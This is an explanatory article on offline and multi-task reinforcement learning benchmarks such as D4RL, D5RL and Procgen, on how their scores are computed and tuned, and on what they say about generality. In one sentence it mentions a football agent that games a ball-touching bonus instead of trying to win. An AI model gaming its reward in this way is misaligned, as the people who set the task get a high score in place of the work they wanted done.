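# Benchmarks for offline and multi-task reinforcement learning, and whether their scores measure generality

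## What the benchmarks test and what generality could mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The best-known agents learned by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards they received, often over millions of attempts. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, without trying actions itself. Multi-task reinforcement learning trains one agent on many tasks at once. Researchers in both fields compare their methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks (and, in the offline case, shared data) with a rule for scoring behaviour.

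A high benchmark score means that the agent did well on the benchmark's tasks under its scoring rule. Whether the score indicates broader ability depends on what the designers held out of training and on whether the reward they specified matches what people wanted the agent to do.

### The decision process

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A full definition, such as the one in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), adds a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

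A policy π(a|s) is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. One attempt at the task is an episode, the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value function V(s) is the average return a policy collects from state s. Q(s,a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The discount factor γ makes earlier rewards count for more. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

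Murphy also gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The world is a column of five cells, and the agent can move up or down. The top and bottom cells end the episode, and the only reward is 1 for entering the bottom cell, the goal. With γ = 0.9, moving down from the cell just above the goal is worth 1. Moving down from the middle cell is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the reward comes a step later, and moving up from there is worth only 0.73, because the agent has to come back. So the best policy moves down everywhere. With γ = 0, only the final step into the goal has any value. With γ = 1, both directions from the middle cell are worth 1, since the agent can turn round and still reach the goal, so it can no longer use the values to choose between them.

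The rule behind these sums is the Bellman equation, in which the star marks the best possible policy:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (average over next states s′ of the largest Q*(s′,a′))

Q-learning, the ancestor of many offline methods, starts from guesses for Q and repeatedly moves the left side towards the right.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An offline learner receives a list of transitions (state, action, reward, next state) recorded by a behaviour policy, which can be a script, a person or an earlier agent. The learner cannot collect more data, but the goal is still a policy that gets the highest return when deployed. This approach is appealing in medicine, where hospitals have years of treatment histories but no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients.

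Levine and colleagues argue that offline reinforcement learning is difficult because it requires answering "what if" questions. To do better than the recorded behaviour, the agent has to act differently, and the data may not show what happens then.

The five-cell column shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the recordings contain only downward moves. A neural network trained on them will still output a value for the upward move from the cell above the goal. Suppose it outputs 1.5, where the true value is 0.81, and gets everything else right. The Bellman update for the middle cell uses the largest next value, so it raises the estimate for moving down from there to 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. A policy that follows these values steps down, steps back up, and repeats this for ever, earning a return of 0. An agent that could practise would walk the loop and receive nothing, and within two rounds of updates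 its estimate for the upward move would drop below 1. The offline learner gets no such correction. Because the update always takes the maximum, it also favours the unseen actions whose values the network overestimates.

Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which the return of a simulated running robot first rose and then fell sharply as offline training continued. They distinguish this from ordinary overfitting because more data did not generally prevent the fall.

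The usual remedy is pessimism, the practice of giving low value to actions the data does not cover. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, does this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (average Q of actions that currently look good) − (average Q of actions in the data)

Reducing this penalty lowers the value of unrecorded actions that look attractive and raises the value of recorded ones. With enough weight on it, the false 1.5 in the column would fall below 1 and the agent would walk to the goal. Other methods leave the values alone and constrain the policy to stay near the behaviour policy. Both approaches can miss the best policy, which may lie far from anything in the data. The form of the constraint also matters. If the data come from uniformly random actions, they cover everything, which is close to ideal. But a rule that keeps the new policy's action probabilities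 close to the old ones would then force the agent to keep acting almost at random, whereas a rule that only forbids unrecorded actions would leave it free to choose better ones.

Behavioural cloning avoids this problem by ignoring rewards and using supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the state. It estimates no values, so it cannot overestimate them, but its mistakes can compound. Suppose the learned policy errs with probability ε per step on states like those in the data. A mistake can take it into unfamiliar states, where it makes more mistakes, and over an episode of H steps the expected number of mistakes can grow as H²ε. If an expert could label the states that the policy itself visits, the growth would be only Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes would be 10 without the expert's labels and 0.1 with them, ignoring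 constant factors.

Cloning also assumes that the recorded behaviour is worth copying, whereas offline reinforcement learning can in principle improve on mediocre data. Cloning is a useful baseline because, when it matches a method that uses rewards, that method's score is poor evidence that the agent learned anything from the rewards.

### Many tasks and hidden contexts

The data can come from more than one task. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that learns to make onion and carrot soup from its recordings of two other soups, one with onions and meat and one with carrots and cucumbers.

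In the usual multi-task setting, though, the tasks are fixed in advance. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, a revision of the Meta-World suite of fifty robot-arm tasks, write the objective as an expected return over a distribution of tasks:

J(π) = average over tasks i of (average return of π on task i)

All tasks share the same states and actions, but their transitions, starting states and rewards can differ. The policy also receives a label that identifies the current task, typically a row of zeros with a 1 in that task's position.

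J covers only the tasks in the set, and in this setting the agent faces the same tasks in testing as in training. The label could not identify a new task, because the network has been trained on only fifty label positions and would have no learned response to a fifty-first. A high J therefore shows how well one policy can learn the whole set of training tasks. Meta-reinforcement learning, a related field, tests agents on held-out tasks, but it lets the agent gather some experience on each task before scoring it.

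Researchers use the contextual Markov decision process to describe tests in situations the agent did not train on. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it by splitting the state into an ordinary part, which changes from step to step, and a context c, which is set at the start of an episode and stays fixed until the end. The context can determine the layout of a level, the dynamics or the reward. In Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, c is the number the program uses to generate the level. In multi-task learning, c is the task label. Often the agent cannot see c and has to infer it from experience.

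The tester then picks one set of contexts for training and another for testing. In the zero-shot version the agent gets no further training before the test. The objective is the average return over the test contexts, and the generalisation gap is

gap = (average return on training contexts) − (average return on test contexts)

A small gap between training and test performance is weak evidence of generalization by itself, because a policy that acts at random will do equally badly on both and have a gap near 0. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

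What a test of generalisation shows depends on how the training and test tasks are chosen. *Explore-Go* (2024) draws both from the same distribution. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) keeps the reward fixed and varies physical properties such as gravity and friction. With a numerical context like friction, the test values can lie between those in training (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation), a distinction that *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts from the survey. An agent may interpolate well but fail to extrapolate. It is also easy to invent contexts so unrelated that no amount of training on some would help with the others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that generalisation is a class of problems, and that progress on some could even harm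 performance on others. A claim that an agent "generalises" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to what.

### From many runs to one number

Returns on different tasks come in different units, so benchmarks rescale them. On the normalised scale, a random policy scores 0 and a reference expert scores 1 (or 100). Researchers then have to summarise a table of scores, one for each task and each training run.

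Each run trains the agent again from scratch. The random seed determines things like the network's initial weights and the agent's early choices, and results can vary a lot from one seed to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that five runs on each of fifty-odd Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time, and most papers use only three to ten runs.

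To see how much uncertainty that creates, they ran five algorithms 100 times each on a suite of 26 Atari games. They then drew small groups of these runs and treated each group as a separate published study. The median scores varied so much between groups that the published order of two of the algorithms may well have been wrong. Estimating the median reliably took 50 to 100 runs. Some papers had also reported the best score during training instead of the score at the end, and this choice changed results by more than the real difference between methods.

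Agarwal and colleagues prefer to summarize scores with the interquartile mean, which pools all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 13, the ordinary mean is 2.0, almost entirely because of the 13. The median is 0.4 and depends only on the two middle values. The interquartile mean averages the middle four and is 0.45. It is robust to outliers and needs fewer runs than the median to give a stable estimate. To get a confidence interval, they randomly resample runs with replacement within each task, recompute the summary many times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

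The interquartile mean can hide a lack of generality because it discards the bottom quarter of scores. An agent that fails outright on a few tasks can therefore get the same figure as one that nearly manages them. In the example, raising the two lowest scores to 0.2 doesn't change the interquartile mean. Judging breadth also requires the full spread of scores, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing.

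### Five claims a score may support

Papers use benchmark scores to support at least five different claims.

| The agent copes with... | What changes at test time | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| new starting states | where the episode begins | dynamics and reward |
| new levels | layout, appearance or physics | the kind of task |
| new goals or rewards in a known world | the goal or the reward function | dynamics |
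| new tasks | dynamics and reward together | perhaps only the body and its actions |
| what a person wants | the judge: a person's wishes replace the written reward | possibly everything else |

Driving, an example that Kirk and colleagues also use, illustrates these differences. Joining a familiar route at an unfamiliar point gives the car a new starting state. A different city or a wet road is a new level, and a new destination in a familiar city is a new goal. Towing a trailer into a loading bay is arguably a new task. A car that can handle all of these changes may still drive in a way that its passengers strongly dislike.

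An agent can succeed at one of the first four without succeeding at the one before it, so they are not cumulative steps. One agent may reach any goal in a single maze but fail in every other maze, and another may clear thousands of unseen levels of one game while only ever pursuing one objective. Murphy similarly distinguishes multi-goal learning, in which the reward depends on which state the agent should reach, from multi-task learning, in which whole decision processes differ.

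Pleasing a person is a separate matter, because tests of the other four take the reward function as given. Murphy mentions a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Its return would be excellent, and testing it in new stadiums would not expose the fault, because it would be scored with the same faulty reward.

### Two accounts of general intelligence

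Behind the looser talk of "general" agents lie two more ambitious ideas. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through dozens of definitions of intelligence and distilled them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made this exact:

Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ,π)

V(μ,π) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, kept within fixed bounds. K(μ) is μ's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some reference computer. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), this weighting builds in Occam's razor, meaning that an agent should do well where simple explanations hold.

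Nobody can run this test, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure also depends on the choice of reference computer, and that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, even though nearly all environments are more complex than that. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports Legg and Hutter's partial answer to the first of these objections, which is to choose the reference computer with the fewest internal states. The second is harder to answer, because the infinite sum needs some weighting of this kind to converge.

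Still, the formula is a useful comparison for real benchmarks. The multi-task objective J is also a weighted average of returns, but it replaces "all computable environments" with a list of tasks that the designers chose, usually with equal weights. Υ's claim to generality depends on including all those environments, so the claim does not extend to a benchmark of fifty robot tasks.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone is not a measure of intelligence. Skill also depends on prior knowledge and experience, so a developer with enough data or hand-built knowledge can bring a system to almost any level of skill. When a person plays chess well, we infer intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used general abilities to learn it. We cannot make the same inference about a machine that acquired the skill in another way. On this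 view, no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skill over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, its amount of experience and the difficulty of the generalisation.

The objection applies more strongly to benchmark practice than to the formula. Legg and Hutter remark that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence lies in adapting as fast as possible. An agent facing every computable environment without prior training would have to learn quickly to earn much reward, while one trained at length on the test tasks would not. ARC, the benchmark Chollet built on his alternative, consists of abstract visual puzzles, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test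 may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle. Chollet also grants that if people only want a system to handle a particular task, skill at that task is the right thing to measure.

Offline benchmarks train every method on the same dataset, so algorithms are compared fairly, with equal experience. The comparison stops being fair when some methods have also learned from other data. Even a fair comparison on one dataset measures how much each algorithm gets out of that dataset, not how efficiently it learns across new tasks.

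### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a score supports a particular claim. An agent's return on familiar levels, for example, is good evidence of its skill on those levels but weak evidence of its skill on new ones. Legg and Hutter draw on psychological testing to argue that a valid test should agree with other signs of the ability it measures and should predict other outcomes, as an intelligence test might predict later results at school.

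A benchmark score is reliable if training the agent again on the same tasks would give much the same score. A hundred runs and a narrow confidence interval can show this, but they don't establish what the score is evidence for.

In reinforcement learning, researchers check validity mostly by altering the benchmark. They can hold out the levels, goals or tasks that the claim mentions, or change something that should not matter, such as the camera angle, and see whether the score drops. To test whether an offline agent learned from its rewards, they can replace the rewards in the dataset with false ones and retrain the agent. If its return under the true reward hardly changes, the recorded rewards did not produce that return.

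## D4RL: one task, one fixed dataset

D4RL, short for Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning, is the benchmark on which most offline methods have reported results since 2020. It consists of 42 datasets of recorded behaviour and simulators for testing the policies learned from them. A method learns one task from one dataset, and its score depends on the return its policy earns on that task.

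Before D4RL, researchers usually trained an agent on a standard task and used its experience as the dataset. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) argued that real-world data are seldom collected this way. Driving logs, for example, come from people heading to destinations other than the one the agent must reach. The older datasets were also so easy that they didn't distinguish simple baselines from newer methods. RL Unplugged, another offline benchmark from 2020, covers Atari games and simulated control tasks, but its data still come from agents' training runs.

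Fu and colleagues used only simulated tasks because researchers have to run a new policy to find out how good it is. Statistical estimates made from the recorded data alone were not reliable enough.

### The domains and their data

| Domain | Task | Source of the data | Property it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | move a ball through a maze to a fixed goal | a planner heading for random goals | combining pieces of recorded paths |
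| AntMaze | walk a four-legged robot through the same mazes, with a reward only at the goal | a trained walking policy that follows the planner's waypoints | the same, with a complex body and rare rewards |
| Gym-MuJoCo | make a simulated hopper, walker or "half-cheetah" run | agents at different stages of training | learning from mediocre or mixed behaviour |
| Adroit | use a robot hand to hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball | people, a trained expert, and an imitator of the people | learning from few or narrow demonstrations |
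| FrankaKitchen | use a robot arm to put kitchen objects in a target arrangement | people | combining subtasks |
| Flow | control cars so that traffic keeps moving | a model of human driving, or random actions | learning from behaviour that the policy network may be unable to copy exactly |
| CARLA | drive a car from camera images | hand-written controllers | acting on complex images and a partial view |

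The running tasks in Gym-MuJoCo have four kinds of dataset. The "random" data come from an untrained policy. For "medium", Fu and colleagues trained an agent with soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, stopped early, and recorded a million steps of the partially trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains all the experience that agent collected until it reached the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes equal amounts of expert and weaker behaviour.

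Adroit's human datasets are much smaller, with 25 demonstrations per task. Its "cloned" datasets simulate a plausible shortcut by mixing the demonstrations in equal parts with data generated by a policy trained to copy them.

The first results showed why offline methods need pessimism. On the hopper's medium data, soft actor-critic trained without correction for unseen actions had a normalised score of 0.8 out of 100, while behavioural cloning scored 29.0. In the medium and large AntMaze layouts, cloning scored 0, and conservative Q-learning was the only method to score above 10, with results from 15 to 61. But cloning beat every offline reinforcement learning method on some datasets, including the cloned pen data and the CARLA lane-following task.

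### Stitching

The mazes test whether a method can combine pieces of different recordings, which Fu and colleagues call stitching. Suppose one recorded trip goes from A to B and another from B to C, and the agent has to get from A to C. Starting from the reward at C, Bellman updates raise the estimated values of states back along the path to B, and then back along the path to A. The agent learns to walk to B and continue to C, although no recording shows the whole trip.

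If these were the only recordings, cloning might succeed too, because the only recorded way out of B leads to C. But if just as many recorded trips go from B to a dead end at D, a clone copies both choices and reaches C about half the time, whereas a method that uses rewards can learn to prefer C.

Fu and colleagues contrast stitching with "generalization outside of the dataset". In the example, the agent only has to enter places that the recordings cover. A good maze score is therefore evidence that a method can recombine familiar behaviour, which is useful but much less than being able to cope with a new maze.

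Fu and colleagues describe the kitchen recordings, by contrast, as complex paths through a large space of joint and object positions. Two recordings rarely pass through the same state, so an algorithm has to generalise to unseen states to join them, they write. They say the "partial" dataset includes some complete solutions, while the "mixed" dataset has none and so requires the most generalisation.

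The scores give little support to this reading. Cloning scored 33.8 on the partial data and 47.5 on the mixed data, which should have been harder. Conservative Q-learning scored 49.8 and 51.0. The full task has four subtasks, so a score near 50 means the robot completed about two of them on average. It could do that without stitching, by copying two subtasks that a person had performed in a row.

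Sources also disagree about which dataset contains complete solutions. *D5RL* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024), a proposed successor to D4RL, reverses the description above, with complete solutions in the mixed data and none in the partial data. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a library that hosts offline datasets, does the same. Their version fits the cloning scores better. A result on "kitchen-mixed" is weak evidence of stitching until someone has checked what the recordings contain.

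### The normalised score

D4RL rescales each return with the formula

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

For the hopper, the random return is −20.27 and the expert return is 3,234.3, as *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) lists them. Cloning on the medium data earned a return of 923.5, which gives

100 × (923.5 + 20.27) / (3,234.3 + 20.27) = 29.0

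The same calculation reveals an error in the D4RL paper. The paper lists normalised scores for conservative Q-learning on medium data as 58.0 for the hopper and 79.2 for the walker, but its raw returns give these two scores the other way round.

A score of 100 means different things in different domains. In the running tasks, it is the return of a trained soft actor-critic agent. In Maze2D and Flow, it is the return of the hand-designed controller that collected the data. In AntMaze and the kitchen domain, it is an estimate of the highest possible score, so an AntMaze score is the percentage of runs that reach the goal. One method scored 196 on a Flow task, where the reference controller was evidently easy to beat. An average over all the domains therefore mixes different standards.

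The scale also depends on who trained the expert. Minari has its own datasets for the running tasks, and its half-cheetah expert earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's, so a policy that scores 100 on D4RL's scale would score about 75 on Minari's. The simulator version may matter too. Some half-cheetah scores from robomimic, a robot-learning library, differed from published ones, and its developers suspected their newer simulator was the cause.

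### What stays the same at test time

Researchers test each policy in the environment its data came from. The maze walls, the robot's body, and the reward function stay the same. The AntMaze recordings include trips to many goals, but the test uses one fixed goal.

A D4RL score therefore supports only a narrow claim about generalisation, that the policy can do its task from starting positions like those in the test. Even a method that scores well on all 42 datasets does not produce one versatile agent, because it trains a separate policy for each dataset.

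### Tuning by running policies in the simulator

An offline method's result can depend heavily on its hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the size of the network or the weight on a pessimism penalty. A researcher with a simulator can easily choose them by training a policy with each setting, running all the policies, and keeping the best, but a hospital could not choose a treatment policy by trying every candidate on patients.

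Fu and colleagues tried to prevent this by reserving some tasks for tuning. For instance, researchers could tune their settings on the half-cheetah and walker tasks, but were then supposed to apply them unchanged to the hopper. Similarly, they could tune on the pen and door tasks before testing on the hammer and ball tasks.

Later papers largely ignored the division. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes D4RL's running datasets as the most widely used benchmark in the field, and papers normally report scores for the half-cheetah, the walker and the hopper side by side. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found that many papers tune extensively by running policies in the target environment and do not report how much they did so. Some use different settings, or different ranges of settings,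 for each dataset. A published score can therefore reflect the amount of tuning as well as the quality of the algorithm.

An invented example shows how the search over settings can decide a comparison. Method X produces three policies that score 20, 50 and 80, depending on the settings, and method Y produces three that score 55, 60 and 65. If a user can try only one policy, chosen at random, X averages 50 and Y averages 60. If the user can try two and keep the better one, X averages 70 and Y about 63. With all three, X gets 80 and Y gets 65. Reporting only the best result would make X look clearly better.

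*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) reports such reversals in real results. It uses data from NeoRL, a benchmark with similar running tasks, to calculate the expected return of the best policy for different numbers of trials. On one hopper dataset, cloning led conservative Q-learning by 1,794 to 1,773 with one trial and by 2,179 to 2,072 with three. With 30 trials, conservative Q-learning reached 2,832, the figure a paper would normally report. The search covered 30 settings for conservative Q-learning but only three for cloning.

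Kurenkov and Kolesnikov assumed that trying a policy reveals its true average return. In practice one episode gives only a noisy sample, so Jackson and colleagues count single episodes instead. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Fix a range for every hyperparameter and use the same ranges on all datasets.
2. Draw settings at random from those ranges, train 20 policies, and record each policy's returns over many episodes.
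3. Pick eight of the 20 at random and simulate tuning with a bandit algorithm. The bandit repeatedly chooses a policy and sees its return from one episode, favouring policies that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
4. After each episode, take the policy that the bandit currently rates highest and look up its true average return.

Repeating the last two steps 500 times gives a curve of performance against the number of trial episodes. A reader who can run only ten episodes can look up the performance at ten on the curve.

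Jackson and colleagues ran ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets, and none did well on all nine. ReBRAC, which trains its policy to choose actions with high estimated values while penalising departures from the recorded actions, had the top score at some budget on five datasets. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions, had the top score at some budget on the other four.

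The three algorithms that learn a model of the environment and train the policy inside it never ranked above sixth or beat cloning outside the running tasks. Their original papers had reported results only on running tasks. Jackson and colleagues checked the original papers for ten offline methods and found that none reported results on Flow or CARLA, and that only the ReBRAC paper covered Maze2D. Claims of state-of-the-art performance on D4RL have therefore often been based on good scores on three simulated runners.

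More trials sometimes led to a worse choice. Some ReBRAC policies for the hopper had a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum. After seeing one episode from each policy, the bandit often picked one whose episode happened to have a high return, and the curve dipped for a while. Someone who tests a few policies once each on a real robot could make the same mistake.

The same paper introduces Unifloral, a single program whose settings can be changed to reproduce many existing methods or combine their parts. Jackson and colleagues used it to combine ReBRAC with the way IQL trains its policy. The result, TD3-AWR, beat ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets and IQL on seven. But they chose which methods to combine after seeing results on those same nine datasets, so a test on new datasets would be more convincing.

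Some newer work does state its budget. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of choosing and improving pretrained policies within a budget of 160,000 online interaction steps.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) addressed uneven tuning by tuning every algorithm heavily in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, about 200 for most algorithm-dataset pairs. On the 49 datasets where they also ran the original implementations with recommended settings, tuning moved IQL ahead of BCQ, an older method that restricts the policy to actions like those in the data. Cloning also became much more competitive than earlier leaderboards had suggested. No algorithm dominated, and different selections of datasets produced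 conflicting rankings.

Heavy tuning is a reasonable way to find out what each algorithm can achieve, but the resulting scores are a poor guide for anyone who can deploy only one policy. The left end of Jackson and colleagues' curves matters most for that user, and few published D4RL scores come from there.

### Adding data from related tasks

The agents that produced D4RL's running data were all learning the task used in the test. Real datasets are more varied. In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) found that several popular methods got worse when given extra recordings of the same robot doing other things, although the added data might be expected to help.

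Their testbed, MOOD, has 15 tasks for four simulated bodies: a cheetah, a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. They trained agents on each task and kept a tenth of the experience. For the three simpler bodies, they added data from an agent that sought out novel states. They then merged the data for each body and recalculated the rewards for one target task. Each merged dataset still contained everything in the corresponding single-task dataset.

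The clearest failure came from AWAC, a method that copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high estimated value. It could teach the humanoid to stand from any one of three datasets, which recorded an agent learning to stand, walk or run. When Cetin and colleagues gave it all three together, it scored close to zero.

The table shows the sum of the average scores for the four bodies. TD3+BC trains a policy to choose actions that have high estimated values and are close to the recorded actions.

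| Method | Single-task data, small policy | Merged data, small policy | Merged data, large policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 360.3 | 284.8 | 373.6 |
| AWAC | 355.5 | 276.4 | 367.3 |
| TD3+BC | 326.7 | 276.2 | 373.1 |

With small policies, merging the data lowered the totals by 21%, 22% and 15%. The paper reports larger percentages because it divides each drop by the total after merging. TD3, which has no safeguard against unseen actions, improved by 30% but still scored lower than the others.

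Cetin and colleagues tested several explanations, including too much pessimism and inaccurate value estimates, in more than 50,000 experiments. The size of the policy network mattered most. The small policy had two layers of 256 units and the large one had five layers of 1,024. The large-policy runs in the table also used five value networks instead of two, but going back to two lowered scores only slightly. Enlarging only the value networks did not work; AWAC's total reached just 299. Policy size probably matters because small policies lose the ability to keep learning as their training targets change. Periodically resetting the small policy's weights improved its results, but resetting a large policy's weights did not.

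The repair shows that these methods can tolerate data from other tasks, but not that they learn much from it. For IQL and AWAC, the totals are only slightly higher than those of small policies trained on single-task data, and the extra network capacity may explain the difference. Each policy still performs a single task.

The experiment also suggests that some apparent advances in algorithms improved D4RL scores less than a bigger network did. With larger networks, IQL totalled 810.7 on nine of the running datasets, against 790.7 for the best of the more elaborate methods in the comparison. On the six AntMaze datasets, it led by 463.1 to 420.9. These results don't prove that IQL is the better algorithm, because some of the other methods used smaller networks, and Cetin and colleagues chose their own settings by running policies in the simulator.

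### Saturation and D5RL

IQL averages 90 per dataset (810.7 in total), so a new method has little room to stand out on the running tasks. Rafailov and colleagues call D4RL "increasingly saturated" and object that its runners are fictional bodies and its mazes are too simple.

Some D4RL datasets are not saturated, however. On the hardest AntMaze data, IQL with a large network still reached the goal in only about 60% of runs. Younis and colleagues ran six methods on regenerated data for Adroit's ball-moving task. Several scored above 100 when they learned from the trained expert's data, but none scored above 2 on the other data. Methods are as hard to compare when they all score near 0 as when they all score near 100, so Jackson and colleagues chose only the pen datasets from Adroit.

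D5RL replaces the fictional bodies with models of real robots and tests some situations that the data do not cover. One dataset records a four-legged robot learning to move at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second. The tests require 0.75, between the recorded speeds, and 1.25, above them all. In another task, the robot learns from recordings on flat ground and has to cross a course of bumps and slopes.

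A later version of the kitchen environment gives the robot camera images instead of exact object positions. In a harder variant, the objects, their locations, the lighting and the camera angles change between episodes. Rafailov and colleagues recorded about 20 hours of people controlling the robot for this variant. One of the tasks requires four subtasks that never occur together in a recording. They distinguish this from stitching because no chain of recorded states leads to the finished arrangement, so the robot must handle a combination of objects it has never seen.

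Offline reinforcement learning did not reliably beat cloning on these tasks. In the standard kitchen, where 1 is a perfect score, cloning got 0.46 and 0.47 on the two tasks and IQL got 0.46 and 0.43. Conservative Q-learning scored 0 on both, though it had scored about 50 out of 100 on D4RL's versions, which use the same human recordings but give the agent exact positions instead of images. The networks and settings also changed, so the images may not explain the whole drop, but the D4RL score was clearly a bad predictor of success with camera images.

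There were exceptions. IQL scored 0.93 on the quadruped's running task, against 0.68 for cloning. On a task that involved sorting shoes and toys into bins, a method that generates actions with a diffusion model scored 0.25, while cloning scored 0.08. Even so, most scores in the randomised kitchen were below 0.15.

### D4RL in 2026

D5RL has not displaced its predecessor, D4RL. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls D4RL the standard suite for offline continuous control, while noting that newer work also uses OGBench, a broader benchmark. Researchers still use D4RL results to support claims about new methods, as Kim and Oh (2026) do in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

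The original software is no longer maintained, so Younis and colleagues have rebuilt the maze, hand and kitchen datasets for current simulators. Minari stores the software versions and random seeds with the data so that other researchers can regenerate the datasets. The new recordings differ from the old ones, so scores on the two are not directly comparable. The rebuilt collection does not include Flow or CARLA.

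The baseline results published with Minari still depend on online selection. Each figure averages three training runs, and each run is scored by its best checkpoint, the saved policy that did best when tested in the simulator. On Minari's new running datasets, cloning averages 82.3 for the half-cheetah, 95.4 for the hopper and 85.0 for the walker, and no other method beats it by more than 2.3 points on any of the three. This is partly because the "medium" policies in these datasets are already good, so copying them scores more than 90. The methods differ much more on AntMaze, where cloning averages 47.0 and AWAC 72.8.

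## Procgen datasets: testing on unseen game levels

D4RL tests each policy in the environment that produced its data. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) instead trained offline methods on recordings of agents playing some levels of a video game, then tested the resulting policies on other levels. Behavioural cloning did better on the new levels than offline reinforcement learning, even when half of the recorded play was mediocre.

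### Levels built from a number

Procgen is a set of 16 simple two-dimensional games. In CoinRun, for example, the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and in Heist it collects keys to open the locks around a gem. A program builds each level from a whole number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. Changing the seed changes the layout, the background and the objects, but not the game's reward function. The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image, without the seed, and chooses among 15 actions.

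The program can always build another unseen level for testing. Mediratta and colleagues used seeds 0 to 199 for training and 200 to 249 for validation, and drew 100 test levels from seeds above 249. The validation levels remove part of the tuning problem in D4RL. Researchers still run policies in the game to choose hyperparameters, but on levels that don't count towards the final score.

The data come from an agent trained on the 200 training levels for 25 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard online algorithm. The expert dataset for each game holds a million steps of the finished agent's play. The mixed dataset combines equal parts of expert play and play by an earlier version of the agent that scored half as much.

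The comparison covered six methods. Conservative Q-learning, IQL and BCQ are offline reinforcement learning methods. Plain cloning learned to copy the actions in the dataset using only the current screen. The other two methods used transformer networks, which also took in earlier steps of the episode. One only copied actions. The other, the Decision Transformer, also received a target return and learned which actions had led to such returns.

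### Results on new levels

Cloning had the highest average score on both training and test levels. The table gives average returns in six of the games after training on expert data.

| Game | Cloning, training levels | Cloning, test levels | Conservative Q-learning, test levels | IQL, test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.48 | 8.26 | 7.22 | 7.74 |
| Miner | 12.36 | 7.85 | 2.21 | 1.66 |
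| Climber | 8.27 | 4.91 | 0.98 | 2.33 |
| Heist | 7.78 | 2.42 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Bossfight | 7.16 | 5.87 | 8.13 | 7.62 |
| Starpilot | 20.91 | 17.69 | 22.42 | 22.88 |

With expert data, cloning beat all three offline reinforcement learning methods on the test levels in 12 of the 16 games, though by only 0.02 in Leaper. It lost to at least one of them in Bigfish, Bossfight, Fruitbot and Starpilot. Cloning won and lost in the same games with the mixed data, which is more surprising because learning from rewards is supposed to help most when some of the recorded behaviour is not worth copying.

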